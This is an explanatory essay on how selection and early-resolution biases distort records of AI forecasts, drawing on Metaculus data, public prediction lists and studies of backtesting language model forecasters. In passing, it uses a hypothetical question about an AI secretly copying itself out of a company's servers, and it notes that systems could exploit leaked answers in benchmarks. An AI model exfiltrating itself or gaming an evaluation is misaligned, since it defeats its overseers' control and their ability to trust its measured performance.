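Forecasters who predict early dates are also often publicly wrong. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1980, someone scoring date questions would have left this forecast out because no computer had won yet, while someone scoring deadlines would have counted the same forecast as a failure because its deadline had passed in 1968.

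Early failures accumulate because the boldest claims usually have the nearest deadlines. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 could be checked on 1 January 2026. The same prediction for 2045 cannot be refuted until that year is over.

Suppose that in 2016, 100 people each name a year by which some milestone will arrive. Their answers are spread evenly from 2017 to 2066, two for each year, and the milestone arrives in 2040. By the end of 2026, 20 of the forecasts have passed their deadlines, and all 20 were too early. Yet the median of all 100 answers falls between 2041 and 2042, less than two years after the actual date, and 54 people will prove correct because they named 2040 or later.

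The newspaper would be judging the 20 fairly, since their deadlines had passed and they were wrong. It would be mistaken only if it treated them as representative of all 100.

### Two public lists of predictions

By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts, with one hit and four misses. The hit was a forecast that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened when a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42. Musk's prediction was one of the misses. Another came from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The other two came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025.

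Scoring these five forecasts as deadlines gives a success rate of one in five. Scoring them as date questions at the end of 2025 would have excluded the four whose events had not happened, leaving only the Olympiad medal and making the early forecasters look perfect.

We can't infer much about AI forecasters as a group from the Ledger's success rate. Even if the five predictions were a random sample, one success in five would give a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to about 72%. They weren't random, because the site's stated rule is to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". It also added the Hinton entry in June 2026, five years after his deadline, when the outcome was already known.

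Grading involves judgement too. Hinton forecast that deep learning would do *better* than radiologists. The Ledger marked him wrong because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of whether AI replaced radiologists, and of his advice to stop training new ones, but it doesn't measure whether deep learning outperforms them.

Sceptics barely appear on the list. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the successful Olympiad forecast, on which he had a bet with Paul Christiano, but has no entry for Christiano's side. One of the six open forecasts, by Yann LeCun, puts human-level AI about a decade away. It could be proved wrong at any time but will take years to confirm.

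The list of open forecasts can also change. The AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 forecasts in its issue of 15 August 2026, including one on whether AI agents would earn revenue. By 4 September that forecast was no longer listed, although nobody had resolved it.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is more openly selective. It has 37 records from 1958 onwards, each marked either "closed (falsified)" or "open", with no category for a prediction that came true. Under its *Methodology & scope*, a record whose date has passed belongs in the archive if the predictor "has been publicly falsified or has retracted". Of its 18 predictions made between 1958 and 2017, 17 are closed and one is open.

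In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Both deadlines passed without such a machine. These forecasts show that leading experts can be very confident about AI and wrong by decades, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without knowing how many similar predictions came true.

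Selection by deadline is visible in the Archive. The closed predictions made before 2010 had an average horizon of about 20 years, compared with only 6 years for those made from 2012 to 2017. Selection could produce this drop even if forecasters did not become bolder, since a prediction made in 2016 could be refuted by 2026 only if its horizon was ten years or less. In 2017 the investor Masayoshi Son said that computers would beat humans on IQ tests within a year and that the singularity, a point of runaway technological change, would come within 30 years. The Archive keeps both claims in one record and closed it on the basis of the first, although the deadline for the second is 2047.

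Some of these failures count for less than others because the forecasts were hedged. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century. That puts F(2000) a little above 0.5, and a forecast made at 55%, for example, should fail 45% of the time. The Archive closes his record as false, just as it does Simon's, which had no such hedge.

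People often use histories like these to argue that AI forecasters are always too early. Muehlhauser (2016) examined a version of this argument, that we should discount today's forecasts because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI. The conclusion may be right, but a list of failures cannot establish it. Forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out would be better evidence. Armstrong and Sotala compiled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had failed, which gives some reason to distrust the experts' dates.

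Even a broad collection of forecasts can miss people who expect AI to arrive late. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes this problem in a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's prediction that no computer would. It also used a survey that apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. It recorded the "within 70 years" answers as predictions of 70 years and ignored the others.

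Authors can cause the same gap even when every forecast is recorded correctly. Someone writing a book about life in 2050 will mention human-level AI if they expect it by then, but may say nothing about it if they expect it in 2080. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, which are more likely to include people who expect late arrival, and found that the median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier. This very rough estimate suggests that the missing sceptics shift the typical date by years rather than generations.

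The State of AI Report's record is less ambitious than the others but may be the most informative. Each yearly edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the team grades them all in the following edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The team is grading its own work, and a record of one-year forecasts is little help in judging anyone's AGI date. But each prediction was listed before anybody knew the outcome, so the outcome couldn't affect which predictions were counted.

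### A checklist for reading a track record

1. By what date must each question be settled, and has that date passed?
2. If not, which answers could already have settled it? If only a yes could, the record favours high probabilities and early dates. If only a no could, it favours low probabilities.
3. If the forecast is a number, can that number only rise, only fall, or move both ways?
4. Did whoever chose the forecasts already know the outcomes, and could both successes and failures have made the list?
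5. Who is missing because their dates are still ahead, or because they predicted that something would not happen?

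## Compiling the full list of questions, including those that dropped out

To find out which questions are missing from a record, a scorer has to start from a list of the questions people asked, regardless of how they turned out. The list could include, for example, every AI question that Metaculus opened in 2022. It should not be limited to questions that Metaculus has resolved, because inclusion would then depend on later events. Lehmann similarly says that whether a forecast is in the dataset should not depend on when somebody collects the data.

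The scorer then records each person's forecast as of a time chosen in advance, and the status of every question on the evaluation date.

| Fate | Meaning | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Somebody has settled the question | The answer, the date of the event and the date of settlement |
| Open | The scheduled resolution date is still ahead | That date |
| Overdue | The date has passed and nobody has settled the question | Any evidence about the answer |
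| Annulled | The platform closed the question without an answer | The reason, and the forecasts at the time |
| Reworded | The terms changed after people had made forecasts | Both wordings, the date of the change and the question's later fate |

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In the autumn of 2025 their AI agents wrote 14,073 questions based on news articles and company forecasts, and kept the best 1,499, all due by the end of the year. Several AI models made forecasts, and in January 2026 other agents resolved 436 of the questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5. The filter had removed almost nine questions in ten, but it couldn't favour early or late arrivals because nobody knew the outcomes yet.

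Filtering questions afterwards is riskier, even if the filter seems unrelated to outcomes. Researchers often drop questions that attracted few forecasters. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, this would remove more than half of the questions resolved in each month that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examined. Some of these questions are trivial ("Will I lift weights today?"), but many are reasonable. The filter also tends to remove questions that resolve quickly, so it could drop a question about a milestone that arrives a week after the question opens, which would disadvantage anyone who expected the milestone early.

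Scorers can also lose questions when Metaculus combines several into a group. A single page replaces the separate question pages, so a list of pages saved one year may not match the site the next.

### Overdue questions that nobody settles

Metaculus lists a resolution date for every question but says the date is often just a guess. It isn't binding, so it can pass without anyone settling the question.

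In mid-2021 Metaculus had 259 questions about AI, at least 90 of them on a separate AI subdomain. An analysis published that July used the 64 that had resolved with a usable answer. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) recounts that this analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. Many of the other questions were not due yet, but the person who wrote many of the unresolved ones said he intended to settle up to 40 overdue questions on the subdomain within a few weeks. Eighteen months later, this had not happened. Settling them could have raised the number of usable questions from 64 to as many as 104, easily enough to strengthen or overturn a weak finding.

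Some of these questions may have resolved since. Prieto reports that 34 questions from a series Metaculus ran on an AI subdomain in late 2019 and early 2020 had resolved by June 2023. He doesn't give the total number in the series or say how many of the 34 had been overdue, so it is unclear what happened to the 40. If the series made up most of the subdomain, more than half of its questions were probably still unresolved. Metaculus now says it will resolve all questions, though it counts annulment as a resolution.

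Overdue questions can bias a record in either direction. Commenters on one of the open questions in 2021 thought it should already have resolved. Forecasters had given the event at least a 75% chance by then, so leaving the question open made them look overconfident.

Deadline questions probably drop out more often when the answer is no than when it is yes. A company that reaches a milestone usually announces it, and forecasters who expected it want their points. To settle a question as no, someone has to check that the milestone wasn't reached by the deadline.

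Suppose 100 questions ask whether various AI milestones will arrive by the end of 2025. Ana gives each a 60% chance and Ben gives each 30%. In the end, 30 arrive and 70 do not. The platform promptly settles all 30 successes but only 30 of the failures, leaving 40 questions overdue. The average Brier penalties are:

| Questions scored | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 settled questions | 0.26 | 0.29 |
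| All 100 questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Ana wins on the settled questions, half of which resolved yes. With the overdue questions included, Ben wins comfortably, and his 30% is exactly right. Every deadline in this example has passed, so checking the dates alone would not reveal the problem.

Ideally, the scorer would settle the overdue questions herself. If she can't, she can still work out how much they matter. Here, Ben stays ahead unless at least 16 of the 40 overdue milestones arrived, and readers can judge whether that many could plausibly have gone unnoticed.

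Scorers can also disagree about which resolved questions to use. In 2023, after critics judged its yes-or-no forecasts about AI to be "near chance", Metaculus replied that they could reach this conclusion only by selecting a small subset of its questions or by treating a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip, which would score 0.25. Metaculus's own analysis covered all 152 resolved AI questions. Prieto reports that it found the forecasts significantly better than chance, though worse than the site's average across all topics. Using all the resolved questions was better than using a few, but it still left out the overdue questions.

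### Annulled and reworded questions

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. The platform now distinguishes "ambiguous" questions, where nobody can establish what happened, from "annulled" ones, where the facts are clear but the question did not allow for them, and it scores neither kind.

Some annulments have nothing to do with whether events came early or late. One Metaculus question asked for the average cost of a ransomware kit in 2022, as given in a yearly Microsoft report, but Microsoft left the figure out that year. Bosse and colleagues had an expert recheck 100 of their questions, and the expert would have annulled three, all because of missing data. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Their automatic system had caught only one of the three.

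Other annulments remove questions about events that happened early or nearly did. A vague definition can go unnoticed while a milestone is years away, then cause a dispute once somebody claims to have reached it. Metaculus could not score a question about when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, because researchers define ignition in different ways. It also annulled a question about whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. They probably did, but nobody could confirm it, so forecasters who had given a high probability got no credit.

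This may also have happened with the question "When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?" Metaculus annulled it after 185 people had made forecasts, with a median of August 2032. Forecasters on a related question gave a 98% chance that an AI would beat human professionals in a forecasting tournament by 2030. People who forecast early dates may therefore have missed out on a good score because of the annulment.

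The bias runs the other way when a question can be confirmed but not ruled out. Suppose a question asks whether an AI will secretly copy itself out of a company's computers by 2025. A credible report would settle it as yes, but the absence of a report would not show that the AI hadn't done it. If the platform scores the question when a report appears and annuls it otherwise, only high probabilities can earn a good score. Forecasters who notice this will raise their probabilities on similar questions. Metaculus therefore says it should annul such questions even if the event clearly happens. It annulled one on whether any prediction market would lose its users at least $1 million before 2023, because resolving it as no would have taken an absurd amount of research.

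Rewording a question can also distort track records, though less obviously. Metaculus strongly discourages changes once people have started forecasting, and usually notes them on the question's page, but it sometimes issues clarifications after that point. If a clarification makes an AI milestone easier to reach, the question will resolve earlier, and people who gave late dates under the stricter wording will look worse than they should. Making the milestone harder after a near miss does the same to people who gave early dates. It is fairest to score each forecast under the wording the forecaster saw, where the answer under that wording is known.

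### Old benchmarks, new questions and surprise reviews

Many AI forecasting questions are about when a model will reach a certain score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. When models approach full marks, developers move on to harder tests. A scorer who builds a list from the tests in current use will miss older tests on which models have already reached the milestones, so the list will leave out successes by forecasters who gave early dates.

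Developers can also abandon a test before any model has mastered it. A question about that test may then stay open, or resolve as no at its deadline, even if newer models could pass easily. On some Metaculus questions, scores rose less than forecasters had expected, apparently because nobody had tried to raise them. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required the result to be submitted to a journal, and nobody had done so. If a platform instead annuls every question still unsettled when a test falls out of use, only the milestones reached before then remain, which skews the record toward early dates.

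Some questions are missing because nobody wrote them. Suppose AI has yet to reach ten milestones in 2020. By 2024 three of them look close, so someone writes questions about those three, and AI reaches all three by 2026. Ana, who expected all ten soon, scores very well. Ben was right that the other seven were far off, but he gets no credit because nobody wrote questions about them. Logging every question that was written doesn't fix this. The scorer would need a list of milestones drawn up earlier, such as one from a survey that covers the same milestones every year.

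The timing of a review can cause a similar bias. Suppose that each year Ana gives a 50% chance of a major breakthrough and Ben gives 20%. Breakthroughs happen in three of ten years, and after each one Ana publishes a review of that year's forecasts. In every review, her Brier penalty is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.64. But over the full ten years, Ben's average is 0.22 and Ana's is still 0.25. Forecasters can avoid this bias by fixing their review dates in advance, as the State of AI Report does.

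### Logical leakage in tests of AI forecasters

To avoid waiting years for answers, researchers often test an AI system's forecasting ability by giving it only information from before some past date and asking about events that have been settled since. This is called backtesting, and the choice of questions can reveal answers.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* compares this to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040, and who will grade your answer. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet confirm a no. The paper calls this logical leakage. It can also reveal that the answer is no. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can work out that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.

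The paper found this problem in two benchmarks. Halawi and colleagues (2024) selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early. Tao and colleagues (2025) used questions that had resolved by August 2024, and at least 10% of those had resolved early.

These shares are large enough to affect comparisons between systems. Suppose an honest forecaster would give 10% to each leaked question and a system that spots the pattern gives 100%. On each of these questions, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 and the system's is zero. Spotting the pattern therefore improves the system's average score by 0.03 if 3.8% of the questions are leaked, and by 0.08 if 10% are. On the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5,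 two leading models of late 2025, was only 0.015.

The paper offers no proof that any system exploited the leaks. If all the systems exploited them equally, their ranking would not change. Comparing them with human forecasters would still be unfair, because the humans answered before anyone knew which questions would resolve early.

Questions written from later news reports reveal more about their answers. One asked whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. The paper estimates that more than 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though it calls this judgement subjective. To measure the effect, the researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on the wording of such questions, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no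 questions right, when guessing would have got 50%. On Metaculus questions it got only 55% right.

The paper recommends using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This rules out the questions about aliens, Sudan and the Queen. The rule is not enough for questions written from the news, which would also have to be ones that somebody could plausibly have asked beforehand. A live test avoids both problems. For example, *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a ranking that compares major AI models on most of the questions still open on Metaculus.

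### Choosing which forecast to score

People revise their forecasts, so the scorer must also decide which version counts. Scoring the last forecast before resolution is a poor choice because it makes everyone look good. Suppose in January 2024 Ana gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Ben gives it 20%. In October 2026 a company announces that it has reached the milestone, and both raise their forecasts to 99% before the platform settles the question. Their last forecasts each get a Brier penalty of 0.0001, whereas in January 2024 Ana's forecast would have scored 0.09 and Ben's 0.64.

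The last forecast on a date question can also hide years of error. Someone who says every January that a milestone is three years away will predict 2023 in 2020 and 2033 in 2030. If the milestone arrives later in 2030, the last forecast is off by three years and the first by seven.

Letting forecasters choose which version of a prediction to be judged on is even worse, because someone who predicted 2027 in one interview and 2035 in another can later quote whichever was closer.

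A fixed calendar date prevents this and gives all forecasters access to the same public information. The date should suit the claim under discussion. To find out who foresaw the AI progress of 2026 four years ahead, a scorer should use forecasts from 2022, even if forecasters had good reasons to revise them later.

Another option is to score the forecast made a set fraction of the way through each question's life. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* includes scores for forecasts made 10% of the way through. This works if the scorer measures a question's life up to its planned closing date. For a ten-year question, she then scores the forecast standing after one year. If she measures up to the actual resolution instead, and the event happens after two years, she will score the forecast from about ten weeks in. Questions that resolve early will then be judged on older,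 less informed forecasts than those that resolve late.

Counting back from the resolution date has a similar flaw. A scorer who uses forecasts made one year before resolution has no forecast to score if the event came within six months of the question opening, and no date to count back from if the question is still open.

Prieto scored the forecasts in place when each question closed, which could be well before it resolved. Metaculus's "spot" scores also use a single date, by default when the platform first reveals the crowd's prediction. Its standard method averages a forecaster's score over the planned life of the question, weighting each forecast by how long it stayed in place. Unlike a score based on a single date, this rewards people who revise promptly when the evidence changes.

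## Correcting a record by using only dates that have passed

A scorer with a full list of questions can remove early-resolution bias by counting only those whose scheduled resolution date falls on or before the evaluation date. She leaves out every other question, even if its answer is already known. For example, a question about whether a milestone will arrive by 2040 stays out of the record until 2040, even if the milestone arrives in 2026.

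Using only dates that have passed discards some settled questions, but keeping them could only add successes. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 2,000 events. Half of the deadlines have passed, and 200 of those 1,000 events happened. Among the 1,000 events with later deadlines, 50 have happened and 950 are still open. Someone who scored every settled question would count 250 successes out of 1,050, or 23.8%, and conclude that the forecaster was too cautious. Dropping the 50 early successes brings the rate back to 20%.

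### Lehmann's simulation and the Metaculus data

Lehmann demonstrated the problem with a simulated forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right. He generated 100,000 independent events, each with its own bell curve of possible dates and a randomly chosen scheduled resolution date. The forecaster knew every curve but not when any event would happen. For each event, she reported the true probability that it would happen by its scheduled date.

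Lehmann then checked the settled forecasts at ten evenly spaced times. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted, so her perfect forecasts looked too low. The frequencies matched her probabilities only at the tenth, when every scheduled date had passed. Lehmann chose the bell curves arbitrarily and expects the same result for any events whose timing is uncertain.

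His real data were the 2,018 settled Metaculus questions from August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people. One of the 35 questions that were not yet due asked whether the US would relist the grey wolf as threatened or endangered before 2030. Another, with a deadline only five months away, asked whether the US government would ban TikTok or force its sale before 2025.

Including the 35 questions, all of them successes, raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points, a large effect for only 1.7% of the questions. If each question counted once, adding 35 successes to the other 1,983 questions would raise a 30% success rate by 1.2 points, to 31.2%. Lehmann's increase is slightly larger, presumably because he counted forecasts, which gives popular questions more weight.

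A list of AI milestones could easily contain a larger share of questions whose deadlines have not passed. If a fifth of the settled questions were in this group, all of them resolved yes, and 30% of the others had also resolved yes, the overall share of yes resolutions would be 44%. A forecaster whose probabilities averaged 30% would seem to have badly underestimated AI progress.

Lehmann reports that Metaculus adjusts for the bias in its public track record, but he doesn't explain how. The zeros that Metaculus adds to individual forecasters' scores after an early resolution do not remove the bias. Someone who holds a forecast of 80% on a ten-year question earns 68 points if it resolves yes after one year, which averaging in the zeros reduces to 6.8. If the event never happens, the forecaster loses 132 points, but only after ten years. A leaderboard in year two would include the small gains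 from early successes and none of the losses.

The 2023 analysis by Metaculus staff defending the site's AI forecasts also used only resolved questions. On the 88 questions with numbers or dates as answers, the crowd's average continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. Any date questions among them could have made the crowd look more accurate than it was if its forecasts leaned earlier than an even spread. The published figures do not separate dates from other numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the crowd's lead this explains.

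### Using the right date

The filter works only if the scorer uses each question's original deadline. Metaculus lets moderators change a question's closing time when it resolves early, so anyone who later downloads the data and filters by closing time could keep the very questions they meant to remove. It is safer to use the deadline in the question's text, where Metaculus requires authors to state the date or period they are asking about.

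Sorting questions by how long they took to resolve brings the bias back, even after filtering. Suppose Cara correctly gives each of 100 events a 39% chance of happening within ten years, and all ten years have passed. About five events happened in the first year. A scorer who puts these in a "short" group and the other 95 in a "long" group finds that 100% of the short group happened, but only 36% of the long group did. Cara appears far too cautious about short questions and slightly too bold about long ones, though her 39% was correct for every event. Hoga and Lehmann left this grouping out of their study for this reason. To compare short-range and long-range forecasts, a scorer should sort them by the time from the forecast to the deadline.

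Filtering also removes most long-range forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends a similar filter for testing AI systems but acknowledges that it reduces an already limited supply of questions. In the filtered Metaculus data that Hoga and Lehmann used, half of the forecasts had horizons of 118 days or less, and the average was 227 days. Good results on such questions are only weak evidence that somebody can forecast AI decades ahead. For the California earthquake forecasts, the filter leaves nothing to score until 2038.

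Nor does the filter help with overdue questions, which pass the date test but have no answer.

### Scoring date forecasts on the evaluation date

Many AI questions have no useful deadline, and waiting until 2199 to score forecasts of general AI would be impractical. But a forecast with a full probability distribution also implies a probability, F(c), that the event will have happened by the evaluation date c. The scorer can treat F(c) as a forecast on whether the event has happened by c. Since the answer is known for every question at that date, she can score all of them, whether or not they have resolved.

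For the 100 events with a true mean wait of 20 years, scored after ten years, the results are:

| Forecaster | F(c) for each event | Events expected | Brier penalty, 39 resolved questions | Brier penalty, all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 86% | 86 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Cara | 39% | 39 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 22% | 22 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The ranking reverses just as it did under the log score.

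The expected number of events is the sum of a forecaster's values of F(c), and comparing it with the number that happened shows whether the forecasts leaned early or late. If more events happened than expected, the forecaster was too slow. If fewer happened, she was too fast. Some difference will arise by chance. When the events are independent, its typical size is

√(sum of F(c) × (1 − F(c))),

which is about 5 events for Cara. She should not worry about a total of 35 or 44. Ben expected 22 events, give or take about 4, so 39 is strong evidence that he was too slow.

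The number of events a forecaster expected can match the number that happened even when her forecasts were bad. Suppose she gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen and 10% to one that does. She expects one event and one happens, but she was badly wrong about both, with a Brier penalty of 0.81 on each question. Both the count and the Brier score are therefore worth reporting.

Both become less reliable when events depend on each other. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. If the presidential election looks like a coin toss, she can pick a winner and base all her other forecasts on that candidate winning. Half the time, she will look brilliant on dozens of questions. A forecaster could do the same with AI by assuming that one training method will work. If it does, a scorer who treats the questions as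 independent will greatly overestimate the evidence for her skill.

F(c) is easy to read when a forecaster has supplied a whole curve, but many have given only a median. Suppose someone said in 2025 that a milestone had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Her probability that it would arrive in the first two years was 13% if she thought the chance was the same each year until it arrived, but close to zero if she thought it depended on research that would take at least five years. A scorer who has only the median has to guess which of these she believed, and the score partly reflects that guess.

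The same problem affects long deadline questions. Lehmann suggests that scorers who can't wait until 2038 for the earthquake forecasts could assume that the risk is the same every year. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes a 6% chance over the first 18, so about six of every 100 such areas should have had a large earthquake by 2026. This assumption is reasonable for earthquakes but much less so for AI, where many forecasters expect a milestone to become more likely as research advances. Lehmann would prefer to collect probabilities for each year from the start, so that anyone can look up the forecast for any evaluation date.

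Scoring at a single date also leaves out when an event happened. Two forecasters who gave the same F(c) get the same score, even if one of them named the exact month. Scores that use the whole distribution reflect timing better.

### Forty-one questions about AI dates

The July 2021 analysis of Metaculus's AI questions shows how much difference this correction can make. Seven of its 41 date questions had resolved. Six of the seven events happened before the crowd's median date, and five happened before the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance. Taken alone, these results suggest that forecasters predicted dates that were much too late.

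The analysis also recorded how likely the crowd had thought each of the 41 events was to have happened by then. It used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life and sorted the probabilities into bands:

| Probability of having happened by July 2021 | Questions | Fewest events expected | Most events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 0 | 7.5 | 3 |
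| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.75 | 16 | 7 |

The "fewest" column uses the bottom of each probability band, and the "most" column uses the top. For example, the four questions between 25% and 50% give a range of 4 × 0.25 = 1 to 4 × 0.5 = 2 expected events. The columns add up to 5.75 and 16 expected events.

Seven events happened, which is within the range but near its lower end. This gives no sign that forecasters were too slow. They would have expected fewer than seven events only if nearly all their probabilities were close to the bottom of their bands. Even with the 11 likelier questions at their minimum, an average of just over 4% on the other 30 would bring the expected total to seven.

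If anything, the crowd expected events too soon. Its probabilities implied that at least 5.75 of the 11 likelier events would happen, and four did. But this could easily be chance. If the events were independent, the chance of four or fewer happening would be about 20% with all 11 probabilities at the bottom of their bands, and about 3% with them in the middle. Since the analysis reported only bands, we can't tell which figure is closer. One of the five likeliest questions may also have been left open by mistake, and counting it as a success would raise the total to eight.

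The 30 unlikely events are even harder to interpret. Three of them happening would be unremarkable if their average probability was 10%, but surprising if it was 1%. This matters because a forecaster who expects distant milestones too late would make most of her errors in this group.

Two other groups of questions in the same analysis allow similar comparisons. There were 41 questions on whether some AI development would happen by a stated date, all lasting less than a year. The median forecasts implied about 17.5 successes, but only 11 happened. If the forecasts were right and the events independent, the chance of 11 or fewer successes would be 2.5%. Early-resolution bias can't explain the shortfall, because all of these questions had resolved, and any that resolved before their deadlines would have raised the number of successes. But AI developments share causes, so this result is less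 surprising than 2.5% suggests.

The other group contained 16 questions with numerical answers. Eight answers pointed to faster or less safe AI than the crowd had forecast, and eight to slower or safer AI. About eight of the answers should have fallen within the crowd's middle 50% range, but only two did. These forecasters seem to have been overconfident but not biased in either direction.

This example is weak evidence about forecasters today, because the questions date from before ChatGPT, many had only a dozen or so forecasters, and progress since 2021 has surprised many people. But it does show that counting only seven of the 41 questions can make forecasters look far too slow, even though the full set does not support that conclusion.

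### Forecasts that were too early when people made them

After filtering, any remaining mismatch between probabilities and outcomes is more likely to come from the forecasts themselves. Hoga and Lehmann found such a mismatch on Metaculus. At a forecast of 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled ones 17.1%.

Their explanation, a preference for early credit, also implies how far a forecaster should shade her answer. On an unscheduled question, a yes can bring points within days, while a no brings them only at the deadline. Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster who prefers early points does best to multiply her honest odds by

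1 + r × (chance that the event comes early, if it comes at all),

where r is the extra value she places on early points. Suppose she believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, two-thirds of which is the chance that it happens early, and early points are worth 10% more to her. Her best report is 31.4%. If the event could not happen early, or if she didn't mind waiting, it would be 30%.

The gap between scheduled and unscheduled questions barely changed when Hoga and Lehmann controlled for topic and for who was forecasting. It also remained when they used only each person's first forecast on a question, or only the last. These checks matter because the two kinds of question differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Elections accounted for 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events but under 3% of those on unscheduled ones, while technology accounted for 3% and 10.5% respectively.

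In the fitted model, the average forecast for events that happened 30% of the time is 32.9% if they were scheduled and 36.4% if they were unscheduled. For unscheduled events that happened 70% of the time, it is about 79%. The straight-line model fails at high frequencies, where it implies an average forecast of just over 100% for unscheduled events that happened 90% of the time.

These gaps seem too large for ordinary impatience to explain. To produce them, forecasters would have to care about 1.2 times as much about a yes as about a no at the lower probability, and 1.6 times as much at the higher one. The average forecast looked only 227 days ahead, and someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would value points today just 3% more than the same points 227 days later. Forecasters may be much more impatient about reputation than about money, or they may expect change to come sooner than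 it does.

Hoga and Lehmann consider the second explanation less likely because of forecasts on questions that can resolve early only as no, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup. People who gave low probabilities get early credit on these questions, so impatient forecasters should give probabilities that are too low. On 197 such questions, forecasts were lower on average than the outcomes justified, though the pattern was less clear. This is some evidence for their explanation, but most of the questions were about sports and other competitions, where forecasters may make different mistakes for different reasons.

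*Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* also reports that people on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, another site for recording predictions, tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be yes. This is evidence that the error exists, but it doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

Whatever the cause of this error, forecasters make it before anyone knows the outcome, whereas early-resolution bias appears only when somebody compiles the record. When forecasters make this error, events happen less often than predicted, but scoring too many early successes makes events seem to happen more often.

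Counting early successes can therefore cancel out forecasters' overestimates. Suppose forecasters give 25% to each of 1,000 unscheduled events whose deadlines have passed, and 171 happen, as in the Metaculus data. A scorer then adds 105 questions that also received 25% forecasts and resolved yes before their deadlines. The record now contains 276 successes among 1,105 questions, a rate of 25%. The added questions make up less than a tenth of the record, but they make the forecasters look perfectly calibrated, even though their probabilities for the original 1,000 events were nearly 1.5 times the actual rate.

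Lehmann warns that a scorer may find fault with well-calibrated forecasts or miss a fault in poorly calibrated ones. The second mistake could also make future forecasts worse, because people who learn from such a record will see no reason to lower their probabilities.

The distortion may be greater for long-range AI forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann expect it to grow with the time a question takes to resolve. Few of the forecasts in their data are long-range, and only 2% to 3% are about AI. Hoga and Lehmann caution against using their estimate of the distortion's size in other settings, so subtracting the gap they found on Metaculus is not a sound way to correct an AGI forecast.

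Hoga and Lehmann considered several ways to remove the incentive. A platform could increase rewards for later outcomes, but it would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. It could abolish rewards, but then people would have less reason to forecast carefully, and their reputations would still be at stake. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to fix a date in advance and give nobody credit before then. For example, a platform could ask whether an AI milestone will have arrived by 1 January 2030 and award all the points on that day, even if the milestone arrived in 2027. This would not stop people from praising a public figure as soon as a bold prediction came true.

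## Correcting a record by scoring unresolved questions too

Scoring F(c) shows whether a forecaster expected an event by the evaluation date, but not how accurately they predicted its timing. Two other scores use the forecaster's whole curve up to that date. Both also count unresolved questions, so the scorer does not have to discard early successes or wait for distant deadlines.

### Two scores that count open questions

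On the evaluation date c, either the event has happened at some time t, or it has not happened yet. The censored log score gives a penalty for each case:

- −ln f(t) if the event happened at time t
- −ln(1 − F(c)) if the question is still open.

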